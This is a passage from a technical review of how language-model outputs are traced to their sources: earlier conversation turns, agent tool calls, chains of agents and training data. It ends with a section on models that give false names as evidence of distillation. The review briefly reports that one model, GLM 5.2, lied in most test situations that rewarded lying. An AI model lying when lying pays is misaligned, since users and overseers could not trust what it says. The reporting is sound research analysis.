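Flat attribution scores all the earlier turns in a single pass. It ranked turn 27 highest, although that turn doesn't mention insurance and so can't show whether the promise is right. It also missed the customer's illness. In turn 24, the agent had drawn a conclusion from the illness and the insurance record, and the promise followed from that conclusion.

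The paper calls this failure provenance collapse. The original source gets a low score because the model has already included the source's content in one of its own earlier turns. When the model writes turn 28, turn 24 already contains the conclusion about the insurance, so the model has little need to attend to the record or the customer's explanation. The low score may still accurately measure the source's direct influence.

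### Repeating the search

*Tokengeist*, which is also the name of the method, repeats the attribution on each of the model's own turns that it finds:

1. Score every sentence in the earlier turns for its influence on the claim. Each turn gets the score of its strongest sentence.
2. Keep the three turns with the highest scores.
3. If a turn comes from the user or the system prompt, stop there, because its content came from outside.
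4. If a turn is a tool result, go to the turn in which the model called the tool. This link needs no scoring.
5. If the model wrote the turn, treat the whole turn as the new claim and return to step 1, using only the turns before it.

The search goes back at most eight links. It then drops any link that scores less than 85% of the strongest link from the same turn. In the airline example, the search goes from the promise to turn 24, then to the health reason and the insurance record. The record leads to the lookup that fetched it, and eventually to the user ID.

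Any attribution method, including AT2 and ContextCite, can supply the scores in step 1. The search produces a map of which turn drew on which, but doesn't divide the credit for the claim among the sources as path summation does. The map is fairly coarse because step 5 traces a whole turn. If turn 24 had also mentioned the flight's departure time, the search might have followed the source of that too.

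### How well the search finds the sources

To test the method, the researchers built a benchmark of 3,970 claims from 685 conversations in which an agent uses tools. Language models drew a reference map of each claim's sources. GPT-5.4 chose the claims and drew a first set of maps, of which 18.9% had formal defects, such as a quotation that didn't appear in the turn it cited. Three of the researchers reviewed 100 maps from this first set and accepted 95%. Three newer GPT models then redrew the maps under improved instructions. In most cases, at least two of the four models agreed on the set of turns in the final map. One researcher settled 52 difficult cases without knowing which model had drawn which map.

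The final maps have no formal defects, but they can still be wrong. Models from one family may make the same mistakes, and no person drew a map from scratch.

The researchers ran the search with four small open-weight models. With scores from attention averaged over all heads, flat attribution found 11–38% of the original sources, depending on the model and the set of conversations, while the repeated search found 82–94%. These are averages over the four models for the larger set, which has the longer chains:

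| Method | Original sources found | Accuracy of links (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, flat | 15.4% | 18.8% |
| Attention, flat, with tool links added | 16.2% | 30.4% |
| Attention, repeated | 86.9% | 52.5% |
| Text similarity, repeated | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| ContextCite, repeated | 78.2% | 48.6% |

The F1 score penalises both missing and false links. Adding the tool links from step 4 to flat attribution improved the links but barely helped it find original sources, so most of the gain in finding them came from repeating the search.

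The share of sources found can make a method look better than it is, as the row for text similarity shows. This scorer compares only wording. It got most of the links wrong but still found three quarters of the sources, partly because a repeated search returns many more turns than a single pass. The 52.5% is a better guide to how far to trust a whole map.

Flat attribution might also miss sources because they are far back in the conversation. To check this, the researchers separated the number of turns from the number of links. In the smaller set, among sources at most four turns back, flat attribution found 65.0% of those one link away, 29.9% of those two or three links away, and none of those more than three links away. This is good evidence for provenance collapse. The number of turns also mattered. In the larger set, flat attribution found 59.1% of the one-link sources within four turns,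 but only 18.6% of those ten or more turns back.

The benchmark favours claims that contain details such as an ID or restate a tool result, so its long chains nearly always run through tool calls. It is unclear how well the method would work on an ordinary conversation.

### What could account for a claim and what caused it

The reference maps show which turns contain the information needed to account for a claim, but the model may have written the claim for another reason. Suppose the airline's agent promised a full refund to everyone who cancelled. A map could still lead to the turns about the illness and the insurance record, because together they would justify the promise.

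The distinction matters more when another model does the tracing. GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's turns in the larger set, and its attention is not public, so the small models read the finished transcripts. Their attention shows how they process the text, which may differ from how GPT-4.1 produced it, but it is still useful for finding the record needed to check the refund.

The researchers also had two of the small models rewrite the agents' turns and trace their own text. Repeating the search helped about as much as before. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of sources found in the airline conversations rose from 31.3% to 89.3%. In a sample of these turns, the attention values that the method used were nearly identical to those during writing. But a model can attend to a turn without that turn changing the outcome.

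Finding what caused a model's statement requires changing part of the conversation and running it again. In an example from *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for a similar method, t-SNE, instead. The model reused a setting from its UMAP code that was wrong for the new code. When the researchers removed the earlier reply, the model wrote correct code.

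Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made such changes systematically in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They selected 237 conversations in which the user revealed a task bit by bit and the model did worse than when it received the whole task at once. They replaced one of the model's replies with "Acknowledged." and had the model answer the user's later messages again. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final answer. On average, though, 57.6% of the replacements in a conversation changed nothing, and 10.8% made the answer worse.

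Because these conversations had gone badly, some would have improved on any second attempt. Li and colleagues therefore reran 40 of them with Qwen3-14B without changing the reply. Replacing the reply still gave better results than rerunning alone, by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also found that the amount of attention a reply received did not distinguish replies whose replacement helped from those whose replacement changed nothing. That result comes from one model and three kinds of task, but it is a reason not to assume that an attention-based map shows causes.

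Rerunning a conversation doesn't always single out one cause either. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly redraws one of an agent's decisions and reruns everything after it. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) uses an invented chain of steps to show how this can go wrong. The chain starts with an irrelevant step, then a retrieval step returns one of two values with equal probability, and a later tool call copies that value 90% of the time. The outcome is the average of the retrieved value and the one the tool call used. Redrawing the irrelevant step and rerunning the rest also redraws the retrieval, so it changes the average outcome by exactly as much as redrawing the retrieval itself.

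One remedy is to pick the latest step that still has an effect. In 60 simulated runs, that step was always the tool call. Another remedy is to rerun the later steps with the same random draws as in the original run. The retrieval then had the largest effect in 52 of the 60 runs. Mahale considers both answers defensible, since the outcome became settled at the tool call but the choice made at retrieval had the most influence on it.

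*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests a model's diagnosis of an agent's failed run by trying a repair. The model picks one step of the run and proposes a different action. The benchmark restores the run to that point, makes the change and lets the agent continue five times. The score is the success rate of these runs minus the success rate when the agent repeats its original action. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. This method avoids having to decide which step was the true cause of the failure. Other benchmarks compare a diagnosis with a label for the decisive step, but labels are open to dispute, and on some of those benchmarks always naming the last step is right 67–96% of the time. A successful repair shows where the run could still have been saved, which may be later than the original mistake.

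### A false figure passed between agents

Companies also chain several agents together, so that each works from the text of the one before. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes a chain that analyses company accounts. A Researcher, the only agent that sees the official filings, extracts figures from them. An Analyst then calculates changes and ratios, a Writer turns these into a report, and a Reviewer checks that the report is consistent.

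Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures in the Researcher's output for 140 questions. They then tried to detect the errors at every stage in two ways. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to the filings, and a simple program compared the numbers with the correct ones. In their example, Boeing's cost of goods sold was $63.1 billion and the false figure was $71.2 billion:

| Agent | What the false figure becomes | Errors GPT-4o detected | Errors the program detected |
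|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Costs of $71.2 billion | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | A rise of 8.3% in a year | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | "Significant cost headwinds" | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | A conclusion approved as sound | 50.9% | 67.1% |

This makes the error harder to check, because "headwinds" matches no number in the filing. Unlike snowballing within one response, it requires no new false claim to defend the old one.

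By the end, both methods missed 23.7% of the errors. Singh and Pawar count these as surviving undetected, but some may have dropped out of the text, which could explain part of the fall in detection. In a second experiment, with agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 60.7% of the planted figures were still in the final report when nobody checked for them.

The second experiment also compared checking at different times. When a check ran after every agent and passed corrections on to the next, 16.2% of the false figures survived, compared with 58.4% when the only check came at the end. This comparison favors repeated checks, because the final check could flag errors but no agent was left to correct them. Singh and Pawar also report that 89.3% of errors escape the check before the Reviewer, but that percentage seems to be based on all 346 errors, many of which earlier checks had already caught.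 Checking early still makes sense, since the first check alone caught 75.4% of errors.

If the system keeps every agent's output, one could in principle trace the "headwinds" back to the 8.3%, then to the $71.2 billion, and compare that with the filing. *Tokengeist* has not been tested on conversations between several agents. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) points out that logs often record what agents wrote but not which information each one used, and proposes making the text traceable as it is generated.

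Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that errors became less common along chains of agents answering questions on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. In chains of three agents, a score for unsupported or false claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last.

The two studies are compatible because one measures how easily a check detects a planted error, while the other measures how much of the text is unsupported or false. The conditions also differed. Each agent in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains received the original question and all the earlier answers, and a model could check claims on those topics using what it had learned in training. A model is much less likely to have learned Boeing's costs in a particular year.

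Some of the improvement probably came from the choice of models. In the main runs, GPT-5.3 seems to have always gone first and Llama-3-70B last in the longer chains, because each model's average score matches the average for its position. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338. So revision by later agents does seem to help, but less than the main result suggests.

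The later agents also removed some correct information. From one agent to the next, they corrected 35.2% of the claims that the researchers followed, left 21.3% as false as before, made 7.3% worse and deleted 11.4%. Factual accuracy fell slightly over the three agents, from 0.789 to 0.769.

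## Tracing generated words to training text

A claim in a model's reply may come from its training rather than from the conversation. Training-data attribution is the search for the training text responsible for such a claim. The model's own words complicate this search too. The model may draw on training text the first time it writes a name, then copy the name from its own reply the second time.

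### First mentions and copies

Suppose the biography of the invented scientist names her doctoral supervisor, Halvorsen, twice, and the name is a single token. The model gives the name a probability of 0.05 at the first mention and, with that mention in its context, 0.95 at the second. A token's loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the two losses are 3.00 and 0.05. A method that adds up losses over the reply will mostly explain the first mention, which accounts for 98% of the name's total loss.

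That emphasis is right for someone who wants to know where the model got the name. But a reader might ask for the source of the second mention. To produce that mention, the model needs little from its training except the ability to copy a name from its context. A useful answer would trace the second mention to the first, and the first to the training text.

A high probability doesn't prove that the model copied a word from earlier in the text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes a model that continues a Harry Potter book almost word for word from a very short prompt, with each original word far more probable than the alternatives. Those high probabilities come from memorised training text. One could tell the two cases apart by deleting the first "Halvorsen" and recalculating the probability of the second. If it falls from 0.95 to about 0.05, the model was relying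 on the first mention.

A high probability also does not prove that the words occur in the training data. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, had Pythia-6.9B continue quotations from Wikipedia articles on four technical subjects. They collected every run of six tokens in which the model gave each token a probability of at least 0.9. Only 41% of these runs appeared in the training data, and 21% repeated part of the prompt. The 41% figure may be somewhat too low because the model and the search index divide text into tokens differently.

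Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter test of memorisation, because a model can count from 1 to 1,000 without having memorised that sequence. They compare a model trained on a text with one trained on the same data without it, and call the text memorised only if the first model's loss on it falls below the lowest loss the second ever reaches. The same comparison would distinguish the two mentions of Halvorsen. Leaving out a document about the scientist might raise the loss on the first mention from 3 to 6, but it would barely affect the loss on the second, which the model could still copy from the first.

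### Gradients and whole replies

Retraining a large model for every document is far too expensive. Influence functions instead estimate how an output would change if developers added a passage z to the training data:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, f is the quantity to explain, and L is the loss on the passage. The gradient, ∇, describes how a quantity responds to small changes in the weights. H describes the curvature of the training loss, and so how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises with such changes.

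If f is the log-probability of a reply, it is the sum of the log-probabilities of the reply's tokens, each conditioned on the earlier words, so a passage's influence on the reply is the sum of its influences on those tokens. These influences depend on gradients, so the losses of 3.00 and 0.05 are only a rough guide to the weight of each mention. The gradient with respect to the network's score for the name has size 1 − p, which is 0.95 for the first mention and 0.05 for the second. The first therefore counts about 19 times as much, although its loss is 60 times as large. If f covers only the second mention, the top passages will probably teach the model to reuse names, whether or not they mention the scientist.

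Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They caution that its estimates match the effect of retraining poorly and better describe a small adjustment that keeps the model close to its current state. They also found that a training passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. A document saying that "Halvorsen supervised" the scientist could therefore get almost no credit if the biography names the scientist before Halvorsen.

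Even for a first mention, the top passages often don't state the fact. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that link the two halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. For 261 facts, only the first model gave the right answer. Among the ten sentences with the most influence on each of these answers, 66% named just one half of the fact and 19% named both. A sentence that mentions only Paris can still make "Paris" a likelier answer, so these results aren't necessarily mistakes. But a user who looks to these sentences for evidence of the claim usually won't find it.

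*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces DABGO, a method that starts from the generated text. It makes two copies of the model and trains one to make the text more likely and the other to make it less likely, in ten steps each. It then calculates the loss of every training passage under both copies and counts the passages whose loss differs most as the most influential.

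DABGO uses the average loss over the generated text and calculates each token's loss taking the model's earlier words as given. A name copied from earlier in the reply therefore adds almost nothing to the total loss. The first mention can also have little effect. In a reply of 200 tokens with an average loss of 0.5, a first mention with a loss of 3.00 makes up only 3% of the total. The top passages may then explain the subject or style of the reply without containing the name.

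Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on small GPT-2-style models. For each of four generated texts, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 passages that DABGO ranked highest from the training data and retrained the model. The loss on the generated text rose more than when they removed passages chosen by three other methods. This is good evidence that the passages mattered to the text as a whole, though they tested only four texts. DABGO can also highlight individual words, but only in the training passages, and Berdoz and colleagues say they have not established that those words have a causal role.

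Gradients can also reflect form more than content. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning examples from different benchmarks had similar gradients when they shared an answer format, with an adjusted similarity of about 0.4. The same questions posed in two different kinds of format, such as multiple choice and true/false, had a similarity near zero. Kim and colleagues measured plain gradient similarity, so the result may not fully apply to influence functions or DABGO. It is still a reason to check whether a top-ranked passage shares content with a reply or only its format.

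### Verbatim matches

A much faster approach is to search the training data for the model's exact words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the open OLMo models, whose training data contains about 4.6 trillion tokens. It finds the longest stretches of a reply that appear word for word in the data, keeps those with the most and rarest words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. Tracing a typical reply takes about 4.5 seconds.

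OLMoTrace compares strings without using the model's probabilities, so it doesn't condition on the earlier words as a loss does. Both mentions of Halvorsen can match the same documents, even if the model copied the second from the first. The phrase "at the age of 30" will match many documents about other people, although the model calculated the scientist's age from a birth year it had already written. Liu and colleagues warn users not to read the matches as causes of the output or as evidence for it.

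Many short matches are coincidences. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, built a similar tool and tested it on sentences that were not in the training data. The matches still averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens, and the longest was 49 tokens. Their stricter measure therefore counts only matches of at least 50 tokens and excludes stretches where the model repeats a phrase in a loop. When prompted with ordinary sentences, the models produced such a match in 0.4–2.8% of replies. Matches this long are much stronger evidence of copying from training text, but a single name or date is too short to be counted.

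Copying within a reply can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that when identifiers (the names of variables and functions) are changed, each occurrence of a new name breaks up the match with the source. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 it ranked the true source much lower than did a method that compares overlapping fingerprints of the code. If a model picks a new name once and then reuses it, each reuse could break up the match in the same way.

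*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgments by OLMo-2-32B and found 86% of the matching tokens in the chain of thought and about 1% in the final decision, probably partly because the decision is short. Training text could still have influenced the decision through the chain of thought, but a match can't show whether it did. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise notes that verbatim matches don't explain how a model combines material from several sources. The same difficulty arises when tracing a sentence to a teacher model whose outputs served as training text.

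### STIM: three sources for one token

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, include the model's earlier words among the possible sources. Their method, STIM, takes one token of a written solution and considers the 20 tokens that the model found most probable at that position. It then measures how closely their order matches their order by frequency in the training corpus. It does this with three kinds of frequency:

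- **The words just before.** STIM finds the longest run of preceding words that appears in the corpus followed by the chosen token. It counts how often each of the 20 candidates follows that run.
- **The prompt.** STIM picks the five prompt tokens with the most effect on the chosen token, and counts how often each candidate occurs together with them.
- **The answer so far.** STIM finds the shortest opening part of the answer that leads the model to write the chosen token without the prompt. It picks the five most important tokens in that part and counts again.

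Each score is a Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The source with the highest score counts as the leading one.

Li and colleagues studied only the first wrong step of each solution, because later errors may follow from earlier ones. In one of their examples, a hunter kills 12 cougars and three times as many wolves. The model writes 3 × 3 = 9 wolves instead of 3 × 12 = 36, then adds 9 and 12 to get 21 animals. The addition is correct, but the total is wrong because the wolf count was wrong, so a search for a misleading pattern behind "21" would miss the cause.

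They tested OLMo 2 13B on maths word problems, bare calculations, counting fruit in a list and capitalising book titles. Each task also had an unfamiliar version, with changes such as binary numbers, rarer fruit or a request to capitalise only the last word. For each version, they sampled 200 wrong solutions. An automatic checker found the first wrong step, and GPT-4o picked out the wrong tokens. The leading sources were:

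| Task | Words just before | Answer so far | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems, familiar | 67.3% | 12.7% | 20.0% |
| Word problems, unfamiliar | 47.4% | 29.9% | 22.7% |
| Calculations, familiar | 51.7% | 18.6% | 29.7% |
| Calculations, unfamiliar | 44.3% | 25.3% | 30.4% |
| Counting, familiar | 52.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Counting, unfamiliar | 66.3% | 20.7% | 13.0% |
| Capitalisation, familiar | 64.7% | 14.1% | 21.2% |
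| Capitalisation, unfamiliar | 64.9% | 18.5% | 16.6% |

In every row, the words just before the error were most often the main influence on the wrong token, accounting for up to 67% of wrong tokens. The same was true in a repeat of two tasks with the 7B model, where the highest share was 57%.

The words just before an error are nearly always the model's own too, so the first two columns can be added together. By that count, text from within the answer ranked first for 70–87% of the wrong tokens. The share for the answer so far would probably be higher if the study had included later steps, where the model builds on its earlier mistakes.

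In one counting problem, the list contains "pitanga" six times, but the model wrote that it appears 5 times. For the token "5", the score was 0.81 for the words just before it, 0.24 for the answer so far and 0.03 for the prompt. Li and colleagues point out that "appearing 5" is common in the training corpus and conclude that the model followed this pattern instead of counting.

The correlation doesn't prove that explanation. A language model learns to predict its training text, so its probabilities should often follow the word frequencies there, whatever determines its final choice. After "appearing", for example, small numbers may be more common than large ones, and a model that had miscounted for another reason could still rank the numbers in that order. Testing the explanation would require changing the preceding words, or retraining without the pattern, and checking whether the "5" disappears.

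The score can also be high when the chosen token is rare. Suppose the model's first choice is the least frequent of the 20 candidates, while the other 19 are in the same order on both lists. The correlation is still 0.71, because it gives the chosen token no more weight than the others.

The frequencies may be inexact. Li and colleagues counted words in the Dolma 1.7 corpus, which they describe as OLMo 2's training data, but Liu and colleagues list a different corpus for the 32B OLMo 2 model.

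STIM is somewhat useful for finding errors. In a wrong step, the highest-scoring token was one of the wrong tokens about 30% of the time, compared with about 14% for a random token. But a high score doesn't by itself indicate an error, since correct steps scored higher than wrong ones on the familiar tasks.

Like DABGO, STIM takes the earlier words as given when it calculates the model's probabilities. It can also identify those words as the leading source, but it doesn't trace where they came from. For the second "Halvorsen", it might identify the earlier part of the answer as the source, and someone would still have to find out where the first "Halvorsen" came from.

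## Models that name themselves and models trained on another's output

*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports a July 2026 test in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, identified itself as Anthropic's model Claude in 4 of 10 runs. Three days later it gave its own name every time. A false name can have various causes, though people often take it as a sign of distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Much of what the model writes about itself after giving a false name may follow from that name.

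### Where a false name can come from

The simplest source of the name a model gives itself is the prompt. A company that hosts a model may add a hidden system prompt that names the assistant. Token counts can reveal this, because a user who sends only "hi" shouldn't be billed for dozens of input tokens. The company may also be running a different model from the one it advertises. *Forty Questions* (2026) checks for this using one-word answers. A model that answers "petrichor" where most others say "lavender" tends to do so again, and enough of these habits identify it. Of 96 services tested, 92 matched the model they claimed to offer, and one was running a substitute.

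A second source is identity training, in which the developer teaches the model its name. If this training has gaps, the false name should appear mainly in certain languages or phrasings, and more training should remove it. K3's sudden improvement suggests that Moonshot changed something on its servers. Identity training also seems to cover only the family name. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without a system prompt. The models could identify their family but not their version, such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5.

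The third source is web text, which contains many chatbot transcripts and articles about chatbots. The pre-training data of the open model OLMo-3 mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek 65,831 times, according to *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*. A model that has learned to act as an AI assistant, but not which one, may give a name that is common in its training data. Testing the model before its assistant training can show whether it already gave that name.

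Distillation is the fourth source. The teacher's answers may contain its name. A careful developer would delete or replace it, but the same post shows that deleting names isn't always enough.

### Learning a name from a style

The experiment used 1,000 everyday questions, with answers from several teacher models and from people. It dropped every item that mentioned a model, a lab or AI, then fine-tuned open models on the rest. Each model then answered each of 22 questions about its identity eight times.

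In the base version of OLMo-3-32B, 25.6% of answers identified the model as a GPT model and 4.0% as Claude. Fine-tuning it on human-written answers changed these shares to 45.5% and 2.8%. Fine-tuning it on GPT-4o's answers instead raised the GPT share to 70.5%, and fine-tuning it on Claude Sonnet 4's answers raised the Claude share to 52.8%.

Since the fine-tuning data contained no names, OLMo had probably learned to associate each style with a name during pre-training. As a test of the role of style, another model rewrote Sonnet 4's answers in "caveman" English ("Brazil have many cities"). This removed nearly all of the effect in two of three instruction-tuned models. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, 28 of the effect's 66 percentage points remained, so content can matter too. The fine-tuned models also tended to name older, better-known relatives of their teacher. Qwen3.5-397B, for example,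 introduced itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet after training on Sonnet 4's answers.

Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5, however, hardly changed the name OLMo gave itself. Each condition had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### How often models give the wrong name

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, conducted the first systematic study of identity confusion in language models. They asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions about its identity, stopping at the first confused answer, and seven models gave one. Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, passed, although it had earlier appeared to say that OpenAI developed it and had given a user a link to OpenAI's developer site. iFlytek had denied copying ChatGPT and blamed overlapping training data.

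Li and colleagues also compared the word patterns in the confused models' answers with those of other models. The patterns differed, so the researchers concluded that the false names were hallucinations. The comparison is good evidence that these models weren't another company's model under a new label. It doesn't rule out distillation, because a student model can be trained on a teacher model's answers and still write differently.

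Later surveys covered many more models:

| | April 2026 survey | Later 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 102 | 190 |
| Languages | English and Chinese | Eight |
| Questions asked of each model | 56 | 320 |
| Models that gave a false name at least once | 37% | About 60% |

The first survey is *Some models don't identify with their official name*, and the second is *Who do LLMs self identify as*. The last row partly reflects how many answers each survey collected per model. A model that gives a false name in 0.3% of its answers has a 15% chance of doing so at least once in 56 answers, and a 62% chance in 320. In the larger survey, about 8% of all answers contained a false name, but the median model gave one less than 1% of the time.

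In the April survey, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale named another model in 77% of its answers, often ChatGPT, and Kimi K2.5 did so in 39%. By contrast, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic correctly named their own model family in 314 of 320 trials.

Whether a model keeps giving the same false name is more informative than whether it ever gives one. In the larger survey, at least 95% of the false names from three Kimi K2 models were Claude. Perceptron Mk1 gave a false name in 88% of its answers, but it named more than a dozen different models, which looks more like the lack of a settled identity than the effect of training on one model's output.

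The language of the question also affects which name a model gives. When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT on one question and said on another that DeepSeek had developed it. Training on Chinese web text, in which an AI assistant is often DeepSeek, seems a more likely explanation than distillation from both companies, though distillation is possible. *STEMMA* (2026) used adversarial prompts to try to confuse models, and most of the models that misstated their maker also gave a popular name (Anthropic, OpenAI or Google).

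### What follows from a stated name

Once a reply contains "I'm Claude", the obvious continuation is to say that Anthropic made the model. One Kimi model wrote, "You can call me Claude. That's the name Anthropic gave me." The second sentence requires no special knowledge of Claude, since any model trained on text about it could name the company.

The April survey continued some of these conversations and told the model its real name. Qwen3.5 Plus immediately stopped using the false name. Kimi K2.5 expressed doubt about the correction in one run and was open to it in another. A false name can therefore persist over several turns, but doesn't always.

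*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* assigned names to seven models by adding a line such as "You are Claude" to the system prompt. In 29 of 38 combinations of model and name, the model accepted the new name at least 90% of the time. The models also changed the knowledge cutoff they claimed (the date their training data ends) to fit the assigned name.

Behaviour changed less consistently. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, gave uncensored answers to 17% of questions on topics that are politically sensitive in China by default, and to 85% when told it was Claude. The figure was 62–81% when it was told that its developer was a Western lab, and 27% when it was told that its developer was a Beijing lab. The developer's presumed location seems to matter more than the name Claude. Qwen3-235B gave no uncensored answers under any name.

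GLM's honesty changed for a different reason. In invented situations that rewarded lying, it lied 63–69% of the time without a system prompt and 22% of the time when told it was Claude. But giving it any assistant identity reduced lying to 20–40%, and a system prompt containing only the date reduced it to 43%. Kimi K3 almost never lied, whether or not it was told it was Claude.

A name learned through fine-tuning can be just as superficial. Training Qwen3.5-397B on Claude's answers raised the share of answers in which it claimed to be Claude to 40.3%, compared with 4.0% after training on human answers. The model trained on Claude's answers still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers on the subject, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 called the island's status "complex and contested".

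A name in the system prompt is an instruction as well as a fact, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of a name the model has stated itself. A reader of the April survey suggested that a better test would be to start the model's reply with a wrong name and then ask all the other questions. Ryan Greenblatt came closer to this in an experiment where he wrote the beginning of K3's replies. K3 continued with technical version labels such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which real Claude models never use for themselves. K3 is therefore unlikely to have learned these labels from Claude's descriptions of itself, but it could have learned them from public code or records of requests to Claude.

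### Six statements, one piece of evidence

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer distilled Claude, and that a model distilled from Claude is four times as likely to call itself Claude as one that wasn't. If the developer's model calls itself Claude, the odds of distillation rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%.

Suppose the model makes six such statements in one conversation, giving its name, maker, version, knowledge cutoff, rules and maker's website address, and all six fit Claude. If each were independent evidence with the same factor of four, the odds would become 4⁶:9, or 4,096:9, a probability of 99.8%.

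This is wrong because the later statements follow from the first. The correct factor for each statement takes the earlier ones as given:

P(s_t | s_1, …, s_(t−1), distilled) / P(s_t | s_1, …, s_(t−1), not distilled)

Here s_t is the statement at position t. After "I'm Claude", almost any model would name Anthropic, whether or not its developer had distilled Claude. If the factor for each of the last five statements is 1, the probability of distillation stays at 31%. If each statement is slightly more likely under distillation, with a factor of 1.1, the probability rises to 42%.

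Starting a new conversation for each question keeps earlier answers from influencing later ones, but the answers still come from the same model. Asking many times gives a better estimate of how often the model uses the false name, but doesn't show why. After training on human answers, OLMo would have claimed to be GPT hundreds of times if asked a thousand times.

The factor of four is also invented, and the real one depends heavily on the name. In the OLMo experiment, training on Claude's answers made the model 19 times as likely to call itself Claude as training on human answers did. Training on GPT-4o's answers made it only 1.5 times as likely to call itself GPT, because it often did so anyway. From the same 10% starting point, one statement would raise the probability to 68% for Claude and 15% for GPT. These figures come from a base model after light fine-tuning and may not carry over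 to commercial models, whose developers train them to give the right name. Because of that training, a correct name is only weak evidence against distillation.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked leading models to identify the lab behind AI-written stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified the lab for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the models usually mistook Kimi K3's texts for Claude's. Desai and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible reason. A model's style and the name it gives itself shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence, though, because the caveman experiment indicates that a Claude-like style can itself cause a model to call itself Claude.

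The stylistic evidence on K3 is also mixed. In the honesty tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its answers, compared with 11% for K3. K3 used em-dashes in 95% of its answers, much like GPT-5.2 (92%) and unlike Sonnet (0%).

### The accusations against Moonshot

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of drawing on Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3 and of building a platform to distill American models on a large scale. According to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record.

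Xia's reply doesn't address earlier Claude models. Anthropic had previously accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* bases the accusation on fraudulent accounts, proxy services and unusual patterns in the prompts, not on what the Chinese models call themselves. Such records are better evidence than a model's misnaming itself that someone collected Claude's answers, but outsiders can't check them, and they don't establish how much the answers contributed to K3.

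*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the distillation claims. *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

### Tracing a distilled model's sentences

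When the teacher and the original student are both available, one can compare them directly. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, have the distilled model answer new questions. They then feed its answers to three models: the teacher, the student as it was before distillation, and the distilled model. Each model scores every sentence by how likely it would have been to write it at that point:

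p = exp( (1/n) Σ ln p_k )

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence and p_k is the probability of token k. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so long sentences don't score low just for being long. A sentence of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6.

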